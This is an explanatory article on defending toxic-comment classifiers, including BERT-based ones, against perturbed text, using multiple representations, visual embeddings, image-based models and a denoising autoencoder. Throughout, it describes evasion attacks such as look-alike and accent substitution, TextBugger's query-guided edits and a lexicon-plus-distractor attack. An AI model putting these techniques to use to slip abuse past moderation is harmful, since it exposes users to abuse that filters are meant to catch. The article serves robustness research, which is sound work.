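# Combining text representations to make toxic-content classifiers robust to perturbed text

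## How altered text gets past a toxicity classifier, and why several representations might help

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a comment or message is abusive. Websites and social platforms rely on them because people post far more than human moderators can read. One of the best known is Perspective, which Google and Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its developers count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion.

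People can alter spelling to get abuse past a toxicity classifier. A reader easily recognises "idi0t", but a classifier may not. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. One family of defences gives the classifier several representations of the same text, known as channels: its words, its characters, its visual shape (the glyph channel) and its sound (the phonetic channel). The hope is that a change that damages one channel will leave another usable. Papers often call these systems multimodal, which here refers to several representations of one text rather than to posts with photographs or video.

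### From text to score

Most toxicity classifiers work in the same few steps. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers, learned in training, that places tokens with similar uses near one another. A neural network combines the embeddings into one list for the whole text, and a last layer turns that list into a single score $z$. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, describe a typical design, which finishes by squeezing the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

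$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so flagging text with a probability above 50% is the same as flagging text with a score above 0. Operators can choose a different threshold.

Some classifiers are vulnerable at the first step, where they look up each word in a dictionary of whole words. No dictionary comes close to covering what people can type, since there are nearly 12 million possible strings of five letters alone. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that a deliberately misspelled word falls outside the dictionary and receives the one embedding that all unknown words share, so "idi0t" is represented the same way as a mistyped "table".

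Newer models break unfamiliar words into pieces instead. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that underlies many toxicity classifiers, uses a tokeniser called WordPiece. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. This works well for "communicates", which becomes "communicate" plus "s", but badly for typing errors. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show that "natuee", a typo for "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and no combination of those three embeddings gives the meaning of "nature". As a hypothetical example, "idi0t" might be split into "id", "i", "0" and "t", none of which is closely related to insults.

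How much a typo reduces a classifier's accuracy depends on which word it is in. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A single typo in the word that mattered most to the classification cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the word that mattered least cut it only to 91.7%. Toxicity classifiers are vulnerable to such typos because the classification of an abusive comment often depends on one or two words, and the abuser knows which ones.

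Some look-alike letters cause BERT's tokeniser to replace the whole word with the unknown token, `[UNK]`, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) found these far more damaging than look-alike letters that do not.

Deployed systems have shown the same weakness from the start. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took sample sentences from Perspective's website and altered the insults by hand. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one sentence's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. The demonstration covered only nine phrases, and the edits were chosen to lower the scores.

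More systematic evidence comes from *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which applied nine kinds of perturbation to comments from Jigsaw's public dataset, with 1,294 test comments for each kind. Perspective's accuracy averaged 64.7%, about a quarter below its level on ordinary text, and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 62.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%. Nobody will be able to repeat these tests on Perspective after December 31, 2026, its last day according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

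An obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word, and the results of Kang and colleagues support that doubt. They trained a BERT classifier on one kind of perturbation at a time, and each version did well on its own kind and poorly on nearly all the others, often no better than chance. Training on spellings like "idiiot" therefore teaches a model little about spellings like "id10t".

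### What each kind of change damages

If a person can still recognize an insult after its spelling has been altered, the text must still contain some clue to the original word. For example, "idi0t" looks like "idiot", and "phool" sounds like "fool". A classifier that also represented the shape and sound of words could in principle use the same clues.

The table lists the common perturbations and the effect each should have on the four channels. The entries are expectations based on how each channel processes text, and a particular system may do better or worse depending on how its designers built the channel.

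| Perturbation | Example | Word | Character | Glyph | Phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | idiot → i#dio!t | damaged | mostly spared | mostly spared | spared if it skips symbols |
| Deletion | idiot → idot | damaged | mostly spared | mostly spared | partly damaged |
| Swap | idiot → idito | damaged | mostly spared | partly damaged | partly damaged |
| Look-alike substitution | idiot → idi0t | damaged | partly damaged | spared | damaged unless it reads 0 as o |
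| Sound-alike substitution | fool → phool | damaged | partly damaged | damaged | spared |
| Character splitting | 炸弹 → 火乍弓单 | damaged | damaged | spared only if it sees several characters at once | partly damaged |
| Added harmless words | insult plus polite filler | intact but diluted | intact but diluted | intact but diluted | intact but diluted |

The splitting example comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, a system for Chinese text. The attacker disguises the word "bomb" by writing the left and right halves of each character as separate characters. A reader looking at the whole line still sees the original word, but a glyph channel that renders one character at a time produces four unrelated shapes. The phonetic channel still preserves the original syllables, "zha" and "dan", because two of the four fragments are pronounced that way, though each has a stray syllable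 in front of it. A rough English equivalent is what Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, call tandem obfuscation, where a slash and a backslash side by side stand in for a capital A.

Sound-alike substitution is a bigger problem in Chinese than in English because so many characters share a pronunciation. For example, changing the first character of 色情 (pornography) gives 涩情, which is also pronounced "se qing".

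Adding harmless words works differently from other perturbations because it leaves the insult unchanged in every representation and surrounds it with innocent text until the combined score drops. Kurita and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which removes the toxic signal, from distractors, which dilute it. Using more representations gives no particular protection against distractors, since the added words are harmless in all of them. The effect of distractors varies by classifier. In tests by Kang and colleagues, OpenAI's service kept 81.1% accuracy on text with distracting words but fell to 50.8% on look-alikes, whereas Perspective scored about 64% on both.

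Some disguises preserve nothing of the original phrase in any of the four channels. Kang and colleagues include abbreviations such as "BTM" for "bite me". "BTM" differs from the original in letters, shape and sound, so a reader has to know the convention to decode it. Perspective scored 50.9% on these abbreviations, its worst result of the nine.

### Joining the channels

A classifier with several channels has to combine them before it reaches a verdict, a step known as fusion. The two schemes that matter most here differ in when the joining happens. Write $V_w$, $V_g$ and $V_p$ for the word, glyph and phonetic embeddings of a text, and $\oplus$ for laying lists of numbers end to end. Early fusion joins the embeddings directly:

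$$V = V_w \oplus V_g \oplus V_p$$

Three embeddings of 128 numbers each become one of 384, and a single network takes it from there. Intermediate fusion first passes each embedding through a network of its own, $F_w$, $F_g$ or $F_p$, and joins the outputs:

$$V = F_w(V_w) \oplus F_g(V_g) \oplus F_p(V_p)$$

In both schemes, a classification layer then turns $V$ into a score. Li and colleagues, who set out both formulas, describe early fusion as simpler, with fewer parameters, and say it directly captures how the raw channels vary together. They also call it coarse because it captures more complex relations between channels poorly. Intermediate fusion processes each channel separately before combining them, which requires a larger model.

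Neither formula determines how much weight the trained classifier will give each channel. That weight is learned in training, and it matters a great deal.

### A constructed example

In a simplified, invented classifier, a word, a glyph and a phonetic channel each add a number to the score. The insult "loser" adds 2 in every channel. The classifier then adds a fixed bias of −1.5 and flags any text that scores above 0. Unaltered, the insult scores 2 + 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 4.5.

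Now someone writes "l0ser". Suppose the token isn't in the word channel's vocabulary and the phonetic channel has no pronunciation for it, so neither adds to the score. Only the glyph channel still fires, which gives a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier flags the text as toxic.

If the insult instead adds 4 in the word channel, 1 in the glyph channel and 1 in the phonetic channel, the total is still 6 and the unaltered insult still scores 4.5. But "l0ser" now scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and gets through. The glyph channel's signal survived the alteration in both cases, but in the second the classifier had learned to give it too little weight.

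| Text | Equal weights (2, 2, 2) | Unequal weights (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered insult | 4.5, flagged | 4.5, flagged |
| Look-alike swap, glyph channel survives | 0.5, flagged | −0.5, missed |
| All three channels damaged | −1.5, missed | −1.5, missed |
| Harmless word that only looks like the insult | 0.5, wrongly flagged | −0.5, correctly passed |

In the first row, which shows ordinary text, the two classifiers detect the insult with equal confidence. A training set of normally spelled insults therefore gives developers no reason to prefer the first classifier.

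Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, prove a general version of this for a simple linear model. Two sources, such as a camera and a laser scanner, share some information that affects the answer with strength $\beta_3$. The model gives this shared information weight $g_1$ in the first source and $g_2$ in the second. On clean data, any split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ produces no error. If noise of size $\varepsilon$ corrupts the shared information in the second source, it causes an error of $g_2\varepsilon$. A model that happens to put nearly all the weight on that source therefore has an error of nearly $\beta_3\varepsilon$, even though the first source still holds the right information.

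The standard least-squares solution to their problem splits the weight evenly, but deep networks aren't guaranteed to do the same, and toxicity data may well push them to rely too much on the word channel. Kurita and colleagues observe that the people who wrote the comments in their datasets faced no filter and so had no reason to disguise anything. Such text therefore contains few examples in which the word channel fails and the network must rely on the glyph channel.

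Experiments with real fusion models suggest the same. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that each combined three inputs. The action-recognition networks used video, motion and sound; the object detectors used a camera and two depth maps; and the sentiment networks used video, sound and text. The attacks perturbed only one input at a time, but the standard models still failed, and a model with three inputs was not necessarily more robust than a model with one under the same attack.

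Neglected channels are only part of the reason. In the constructed example, a damaged channel contributes 0, but a well-chosen perturbation can push its contribution toward the wrong answer. If "l0ser" made the word channel contribute −1, as a reassuring word might, the equal-weight score would be 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the insult would get past the equal-weight combination too.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the fusion step on perturbed inputs to detect and exclude the input that was inconsistent with the others. Their method improved on earlier defences by 19.7 to 48.2% in object detection but by only 1.6 to 6.7% in sentiment analysis, the one task of the three that involved text.

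Combining text channels will probably also help less than combining sensors. A camera and a microphone are separate devices, so it is hard to corrupt both at once. But the word, glyph and phonetic channels all derive from the same string of characters, so one edit can affect all of them. The third row of the table is therefore a realistic case, and the three-letter string "BTM" is an example of it.

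### The price of trusting one channel

The last row of the table shows how equal weighting can produce a false positive. The word "laser" looks much like "loser", but it sounds quite different and has an innocent meaning. If the glyph channel treats the two shapes as the same, "laser" scores 0.5 and the classifier flags a harmless comment.

Moving the threshold does not help, because this classifier gives "l0ser" and "laser" the same score. Both resemble "loser" in shape but match it in no other representation. Any weighting that flags text based on a single representation will also flag harmless text when that representation alone produces a false match.

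Near-collisions of this kind are common. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that are one character away from "like". A representation that ignores a given change also cannot distinguish words that differ only by that change. For example, they examined a representation that ignores letter order, which would make it immune to swaps, and found that 312,790 of 466,551 English dictionary entries would share their representation with at least one other word.

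The word channel could help distinguish the two cases, since "laser" is a known, harmless word and "l0ser" is unknown. If the channel contributed −1 for a familiar harmless word and 0 for an unknown one, "laser" would drop to −0.5 and pass, while "l0ser" would stay at 0.5. But an attacker could then lower an insult's score by disguising it as a real word. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which people use both for the bird and as a stand-in for a profanity. A channel that uses only the word itself cannot separate these uses, but the surrounding sentence can show which is meant, as in "the duck is swimming".

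Combining representations helps only if three conditions hold. At least one representation must be unaffected by the alteration, the trained classifier must give that representation enough weight to determine the result, and the context must allow the classifier to recognize harmless words that resemble insults. Adding a representation helps with the first condition, but the other two depend on training.

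### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed texts that a classifier gets right. The accuracy loss of a defence is the amount by which it lowers clean accuracy. Since most comments on most platforms are not disguised, even a small loss affects many people.

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate. The tester starts from texts that the classifier gets right and counts how many of them an attacker can turn into mistakes:

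$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{texts the attacker gets misclassified}}{\text{correctly classified texts attacked}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attacker then flips 270 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 30%, and accuracy under attack is 63%. A paper may report any of these, and they are easy to confuse. The attack success rate needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because it leaves out texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, and so a poor classifier can still have a low rate.

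The success rate depends most on the attacker. In a static attack, the perturbations come from a fixed recipe, chosen without consulting the defended classifier. The nine kinds of perturbation in the *ContiGuard* tests are static. In a transfer attack, the attacker tunes perturbations against one classifier and then uses them on another. This can work surprisingly well because different models often share weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that texts tuned against their own offline models also fooled commercial services. An adaptive attack targets the complete defended system, either through perturbations designed for it or by querying it and observing its outputs.

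TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues, shows how querying a classifier helps an attacker choose which edits to make. When it has no access to the model's internals, it first finds the sentences that contribute most to the classification. It then finds the most important words in those sentences by deleting each word and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. For each important word, it tries five alterations, including deleting a letter, swapping two letters and substituting a look-alike character, and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It stops when the classification changes or the text has drifted too far from its original meaning. Human readers still understood 94.9% of the altered texts.

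The constructed example shows this difference. The equal-weight classifier catches every swap on a static list of look-alikes, so the attack success rate is zero. But an attacker who can see the scores would notice that "l0ser" lowered the total from 4.5 to 0.5, and would then change the word's shape as well.

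## Visual character embeddings against look-alike characters

The glyph channel can also be used without a word or sound channel, which shows what a classifier gains from the shapes of characters alone. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) tested this for English in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. They wrote a program that swaps letters for look-alikes, measured how much the swaps hurt the performance of people and classifiers, and then tried to restore the classifiers' performance by giving them pictures of the characters.

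### From a letter to 576 numbers

Learned character embeddings contain almost no information about shape. Eger and colleagues checked this on their version of ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds each word's embedding from its characters. After training, the nearest neighbours of "e" and "i" were mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, in no apparent order.

Their alternative involves no learning. They draw each character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and lay the 24 rows end to end. The result is a list of 24 × 24 = 576 numbers. The similarity of two characters $x$ and $y$ is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

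$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

Identical pictures score 1. If blank pixels count as 0, pictures with no ink in the same place score 0.

Eger and colleagues trained an ELMo model, which they named VELMo, with pictures of characters in place of learned character embeddings. The pictures stayed fixed during training, while the layers above them learned to turn sequences of pictures into word embeddings and adjust each embedding to its sentence. They compared VELMo with SELMo, an otherwise identical model with learned character embeddings. To classify a comment, they averaged its word embeddings and passed the average to a small network.

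### The VIPER perturber

The attacking program, VIPER (short for "visual perturber"), has two settings: a probability $p$ and a set of look-alikes. It goes through a text one character at a time and, with probability $p$, replaces the character with one of up to 20 neighbours from the set. Eger and colleagues made three sets:

- The image-based set contains the characters whose 576 numbers are most similar. It offers "Λ" for "A", but it can also turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b".
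- The description-based set uses the official names in Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters. Any character whose name mentions the same letter in the same case qualifies, so "à" can replace "a". Some choices look quite different from the original, such as the Cyrillic "и" for "i".
- The accent set has one replacement per letter, the same letter with a small mark above or below it, such as "ĉ" for "c".

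VIPER is a static attack because it never queries the classifier. It also does not target insults. At $p = 0.1$, it leaves a five-letter insult unchanged with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, whereas someone trying to evade a filter would alter it every time.

Six people with native or near-native English were shown perturbed sentences and tried to type the originals. Even at $p = 0.8$, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever set VIPER used. Accents barely affected them. They copied 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. They got slightly more characters wrong in the accented sentences, perhaps because more of those happened to contain quotation marks, which people often mistyped.

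### What VIPER did to toxicity scores

The toxicity test used comments from a public Kaggle competition, with six labels such as "insult" and "threat". Eger and colleagues added up a classifier's six probabilities to get a toxicity level for each comment. With description-based look-alikes at $p = 0.1$, the level fell for 24.1% of toxic comments and rose for only 3.2% of harmless ones. The 24.1% counts any fall in the level, including falls too small to change the comment's classification, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. In 55% of the cases where the level fell, VIPER had by chance altered at least one word from a list of 20 common insults and swear words.

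The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Toxicity classification held up better on this measure than the paper's other tasks did on theirs, and lost about 30% of its clean score only at $p = 0.9$. Because random guessing scores 0.5, a 30% loss would take a perfect classifier from 1 to 0.7, three-fifths of the way to guessing.

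### Four defences

Eger and colleagues compared four defences: the visual embeddings alone (VELMo); adversarial training, in which VIPER perturbed the training text at $p = 0.2$ with image-based look-alikes; the two combined; and rule-based recovery. Rule-based recovery, a simple form of normalisation, replaces every non-standard character with the standard one whose image is most similar, then runs an ordinary classifier.

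Visual embeddings alone slightly lowered performance on the two word-level tasks, labelling words by part of speech and grouping words into phrases. On word labelling at $p = 0.5$, adversarial training (training on perturbed text) recovered about 12 percentage points of the clean score, while adversarial training with visual embeddings recovered about 20. Visual embeddings therefore added about 8 points, but only when combined with adversarial training.

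A separate check on 1,000 comments from the toxicity data suggests why. Eger and colleagues measured how often a perturbed comment's embedding was closer to the original's than to a random other comment's. With description-based look-alikes at $p = 0.4$, this held for 81% of comments in VELMo and 38% in SELMo. At $p = 0.1$, the rates were 99% and 98%. So the visual embeddings preserve information under heavy perturbation. But the classifier was trained only on clean text, and an embedding near the original can still be unlike anything in its training data.

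Training on random character replacements also made the models more robust, though less so than training on look-alikes, so part of the benefit of adversarial training did not depend on visual similarity. Eger and colleagues suspect that training on any corrupted text teaches a model not to rely on every word being intact.

For toxic comments, rule-based recovery was competitive with the combined defence, even on the varied description-based look-alikes. On accents, it restored nearly all of the lost performance in every task. The table gives toxicity levels for two example comments from the paper. Both contain the same slur and have a correct level of 4.00.

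| Comment | No defence | Visual embeddings | Adversarial training | Both | Rule-based recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, unaltered | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| First, accents | 0.11 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
| First, description-based | 0.82 | 3.36 | 1.18 | 3.16 | 1.69 |
| Second, unaltered | 3.26 | 2.81 | 3.68 | 2.14 | 3.79 |
| Second, description-based | 0.48 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.78 | 0.40 |

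Two hand-picked comments are weak evidence, but they illustrate how the defences fail. The rule undoes accents completely, since an accented letter has an obvious nearest neighbour. It can pick the wrong letter for stranger look-alikes, and on the second comment it did no better than no defence. The combined defence degrades more gradually, though it lowered the level of the unaltered second comment from 3.26 to 2.14.

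The rule also corrupts genuine foreign words, which slightly lowered performance on clean text. Its standard characters are the English letters and punctuation. Applied literally, it would turn the digits in a date into letters but leave the exclamation mark in "!d10t" unchanged.

### Which look-alikes the test left out

Eger and colleagues did not let VIPER use the image-based set against the classifiers, because their defences rely on the same pictures. VIPER would have chosen replacements whose 576 numbers were close to the original's, making the defences look better than they were. The researchers call this a "very unrealistic white box defense scenario". People also found image-based swaps harder to read, which makes them less attractive to an attacker.

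That was a sensible choice, but it doesn't test the opposite case, where an attacker who knows about the pictures looks for characters that people find similar but whose 576 numbers are not. Eger and colleagues mention, for example, that large and small versions of the same letter get a low similarity from their pictures. The description-based set contains some of these characters, since only four or five of its 20 neighbours per character are also image-based neighbours. But VIPER draws from that set at random, while a determined attacker would search it for the worst case.

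When characters are compared pixel by pixel, shifting one sideways can lower its similarity to the original more than turning it into a different character. On a grid of 3 by 3 pixels, a vertical stroke in the left column flattens to (1,0,0, 1,0,0, 1,0,0), and the same stroke in the middle column flattens to (0,1,0, 0,1,0, 0,1,0). The two lists have no 1 in the same place, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding one pixel to the foot of the left stroke makes an "L", which flattens to (1,0,0, 1,0,0, 1,1,0). Its similarity to the left stroke is $3/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{4})$, or about 0.87.

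Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, made the same criticism and tried to address it. They trained an image-recognition network on 320 versions of each character, varying the font, size and rotation, and used its internal features to find similar-looking characters. Three volunteers removed the unconvincing matches, leaving 697 look-alikes for the English letters, compared with 572 found by matching flattened pixels.

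They also objected that the image-based and description-based sets overlap, so adversarial training had already included some of the swaps in the 2019 test. In their own test, they used half of the shared look-alikes for training and half for testing. Their classifier, which ran a small image network over each character, matched an ordinary character-based classifier on clean news articles, encyclopedia entries and Yelp reviews, and was more robust to look-alikes. Adversarial training again improved robustness a lot. But the results were about as good when they put the flattened 576-number pictures into the same classifier, with the same training. One explanation they offer is that 20 look-alikes per character are too few, so the network memorises examples instead of learning what makes two shapes alike.

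### Reading whole lines as images

Drawing characters one at a time also misses disguises that span several characters, such as a Chinese character split into its two halves. Newer models avoid this by drawing a whole line of text and working from the image, without looking up characters or words. PIXEL, a 2023 model of this kind, cuts the image into small patches and learns by filling in hidden ones.

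Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared PIXEL with BERT after training both on clean text only. With a 40% rate of simulated typing errors, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 23.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The errors lengthened BERT's input by almost 30%, because misspelled words break into more pieces, but hardly changed the number of image patches in PIXEL's input.

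However, PIXEL is less accurate on unperturbed text, scoring 85.9% on clean film reviews against BERT's 92.3%. It is also harder to train. BERT learned the sentence-pair task in all ten runs at each of six learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each training step). PIXEL succeeded in nine of ten runs at its best learning rates and in none at its worst. PIXEL would make sense only for an operator who expects heavily perturbed text.

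Starting from a model that can already read images requires less training. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SeeTok, which draws the user's text as an image and passes it through the existing image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model trained on both pictures and text. Without further training, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 32.3%, compared with 61.9% when the same model received ordinary text. Training on 658,000 examples with their instructions drawn as images raised it to 52.5%. On average over five benchmarks, SeeTok matched the text version, and it did much better on one of them, sentiment classification.

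Xing and colleagues then perturbed the MMLU questions at $p$ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, partly with the accent set from the 2019 experiment. SeeTok lost less accuracy than the text version at every level, and the gap grew with $p$. This result is weakened by the fact that SeeTok had less accuracy to lose. It started about 27 points above the 25% expected from guessing, while the text version started about 37 points above. Accents are also the easiest of the three sets, and rule-based recovery had already removed almost all of their effect.

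Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *MIXAR*, ran a harder test with look-alikes from Unicode's own list of confusable characters. When they replaced each letter with probability 0.1, their image-based models kept 54 to 83% of their clean accuracy, and models with ordinary tokenisers kept 26 to 56%. At probability 0.2, the largest image-based model answered 11.4% of questions about short stories correctly, down from 34.6% on clean text, while the two models compared with it scored 8.0% and 4.2%.

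These tests included only look-alikes that resemble the original letter in the fonts MIXAR uses. Hu and colleagues had trained MIXAR mainly on one pixel-style font, and its performance fell sharply on look-alikes drawn from other fonts and when they changed the font of the whole text. Switching to Arial or Georgia changed SeeTok's MMLU score by less than half a point, probably because its underlying model had learned from images with many kinds of lettering.

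### Attacks on models that read images

None of these experiments involved an attacker who adapted to the image-based model. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) tested such an attacker in *When Vision Fails*, with toxicity classification among the targets. Their defence renders each comment as an image, then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it back into text before passing it to IBM's toxic-comment classifier. This removes invisible characters and converts identical-looking letters to the same character.

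To attack the defended system, they added a few small accent-like marks to each comment. An automatic search chose the marks by querying the complete system, without access to its internals. With at most five marks per comment, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to bring it below 50%. In a survey of 194 readers, however, 94% to 96% recognised each of three altered toxic comments that the defended classifier had missed.

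The marks resemble those in VIPER's accent set, which a simple rule could undo, but this attacker searched for the marks that did the most damage. Like OCR, a translation model that works directly from images of text was vulnerable to the attack, and lost 58% of its quality score.

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting such marks from the text before rendering it as an image, which stops this attack entirely. In languages where the marks carry meaning, deletion can remove part of the message, so they suggest adversarial training instead. Even a classifier that works from images may therefore need the text cleaned first.

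Recent models that handle both images and text still misread writing that people find easy. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 383 images of such writing, including mirrored words, words built from symbols and words blended into pictures. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general models they tested, answered 45.2% of questions about the text correctly, and a model they trained for the purpose reached 57.1%. The trained model did not improve on stylised letters, the category closest to look-alike characters. It scored 26.7% there, slightly below the 30.0% of the model it started from, while the general model Kimi-K3 scored 70.0%. Many of the images could not occur in a typed comment, so the overall scores are better evidence about image posts than about altered spelling.

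A model that reads text from images may also rely on context more than its accuracy suggests. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses long documents into images, on text with scrambled words and sentences, so that context no longer helped. Its accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%. Older OCR systems, which work in separate stages, lost much less accuracy. Abusive comments are often only a few words long, so they give such a model little context for recovering a disguised insult.

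## A character-based denoising model beside BERT

To recover disguised insults, Kurita and colleagues built a model that starts from the letters of each word and uses the surrounding words to work out what the writer meant. Under an attack that both disguises and dilutes insults, this model and BERT had somewhat different weaknesses.

### An attack that needs only a public dataset

TextBugger requires access to the classifier's scores. Kurita and colleagues assumed that ordinary users never see these scores and at most notice which comments a site flags. Their attacker instead works out which words to hide using a public dataset of about 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings, which Jigsaw released in 2019.

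The attacker first trains a logistic regression classifier on these comments. This simple model ignores word order and adds up one weight per word:

$$z = b + \sum_w \beta_w n_w$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears, $\beta_w$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A large positive weight means the word appears mostly in toxic comments. The 50,000 words with the largest weights become the attacker's lexicon. "Idiot" has the largest weight, and the top hundred include mild words such as "silly" and "clown".

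The attack then goes through a comment and alters each word that is in the lexicon, choosing at random between three methods:

- Scrambling keeps the first and last letters and shuffles the others in groups of three, so "terrorist" can become "trerorist".
- Look-alike substitution replaces each letter with probability 20%. It uses a handmade list with one look-alike per character, such as the Greek "α" for "a".
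- Near-neighbour replacement swaps the word for the most similarly spelled entry in a dictionary, which imitates common misspellings.

The perturbations leave quite a few insults unchanged. Look-alike substitution leaves a five-letter word unchanged with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. Scrambling leaves it unchanged one time in six if the three middle letters are all different and every order is equally likely.

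The attack also adds distractors. It cuts the comment at a random point, finds the longest run of non-lexicon words that starts in each part, and copies what it finds to the end. For example, "you idiot, the guide needs a new map" might gain a second "the guide needs a new map". The added words fit the topic because they come from the comment, but the attack doesn't select them for being especially friendly.

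Ten people rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, to check that the altered comments were still offensive. No rater saw both versions of the same comment. They rated the original as more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. A test of this size could have missed a small loss of toxicity.

### How many toxic comments got through

Kurita and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier flags. Dividing the fall in recall by the original recall gives roughly the attack success rate on toxic comments, as long as the attack rarely makes the classifier flag a toxic comment it had missed before.

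They tested on about 64,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 860 tweets from the 2019 OffensEval competition. Besides logistic regression and BERT, they tested classifiers built on ELMo and on fastText, which makes a word's embedding from fragments of its spelling. The table gives the recall of classifiers trained on clean text, before and after the combined attack.

| Detector | Wikipedia, clean | Wikipedia, attacked | Tweets, clean | Tweets, attacked |
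|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 34.4% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| fastText | 90.2% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| ELMo | 88.7% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 35.0% |
| BERT | 91.4% | 60.4% | 72.1% | 34.2% |

Logistic regression lost 58% of its recall on Wikipedia comments and 60% on tweets. BERT lost about a third on Wikipedia comments but 53% on tweets, where it ended up slightly below the two older neural models. The attack could have been stronger, since the lexicon lacked some obviously toxic words.

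### From a misspelled word to a cleaned embedding

The defence is called the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder, or CDAE. A denoising autoencoder is a network that receives damaged input and learns to output the undamaged original. This one learns from general web text and the 2019 Jigsaw comments, in four steps:

1. A program applies the attack's spelling changes to 70% of the words, whether toxic or not, and hides 10% of words completely.
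2. A character network of the kind used in ELMo scans each word with small filters that respond to short letter patterns. "Idi0t" no longer contains "iot", but it still contains "idi".
3. A six-layer Transformer, the type of network behind BERT, adjusts each word's embedding to the words around it. The result is a list $h$ of 128 numbers for each word.
4. The model uses $h$ to predict the original word, and training raises the probability it gives to the right answer.

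The last step needs a score for every candidate word, and a model that works with whole words has a huge number of candidates. The CDAE borrows a solution from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), which computes an embedding $c(w)$ for each candidate from its spelling instead of storing one per word. Leaving out a small correction term in the 2016 design, the probability of word $w$ is:

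$$P(w) = \frac{e^{h \cdot c(w)}}{\sum_v e^{h \cdot c(v)}}$$

To predict "idiot" from "idi0t", the model must therefore produce an $h$ that matches the embedding of "idiot". Training uses a sample of the candidates because summing over all of them would take too long.

The toxicity classifier uses the average of the Transformer's last four layers for each word, rather than the predicted words. It attaches each word's fastText embedding and passes the sequence to a further network, which classifies the text. This is already early fusion of two representations. Kurita and colleagues added fastText because it improved performance, possibly because it was trained on far more text. They published no results without it, so it is unclear how much of the CDAE's performance comes from the denoising model alone.

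Unlike adversarial training, the CDAE does not require its designers to guess which words an attacker will alter, but they do need to know how the attacker will alter them. In these experiments they knew the exact method, including the list of look-alikes, which had one substitute per character. This gives the CDAE an advantage in the comparison with the version of BERT trained only on clean text.

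### Obfuscation and distractors tested separately

The next table gives the recall of the two models for each type of attack. "Same attack" means that the classifier's training data was altered in the same way as the test data.

| Test text | Classifier trained on | BERT, Wikipedia | CDAE, Wikipedia | BERT, tweets | CDAE, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean text | 91.4% | 89.4% | 72.1% | 74.2% |
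| Obfuscated | clean text | 60.8% | 64.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| Obfuscated | same attack | 69.7% | 70.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| Distractors | clean text | 88.2% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| Distractors | same attack | 90.4% | 88.2% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Both | clean text | 60.4% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Both | same attack | 76.5% | 73.3% | 44.6% | 59.6% |

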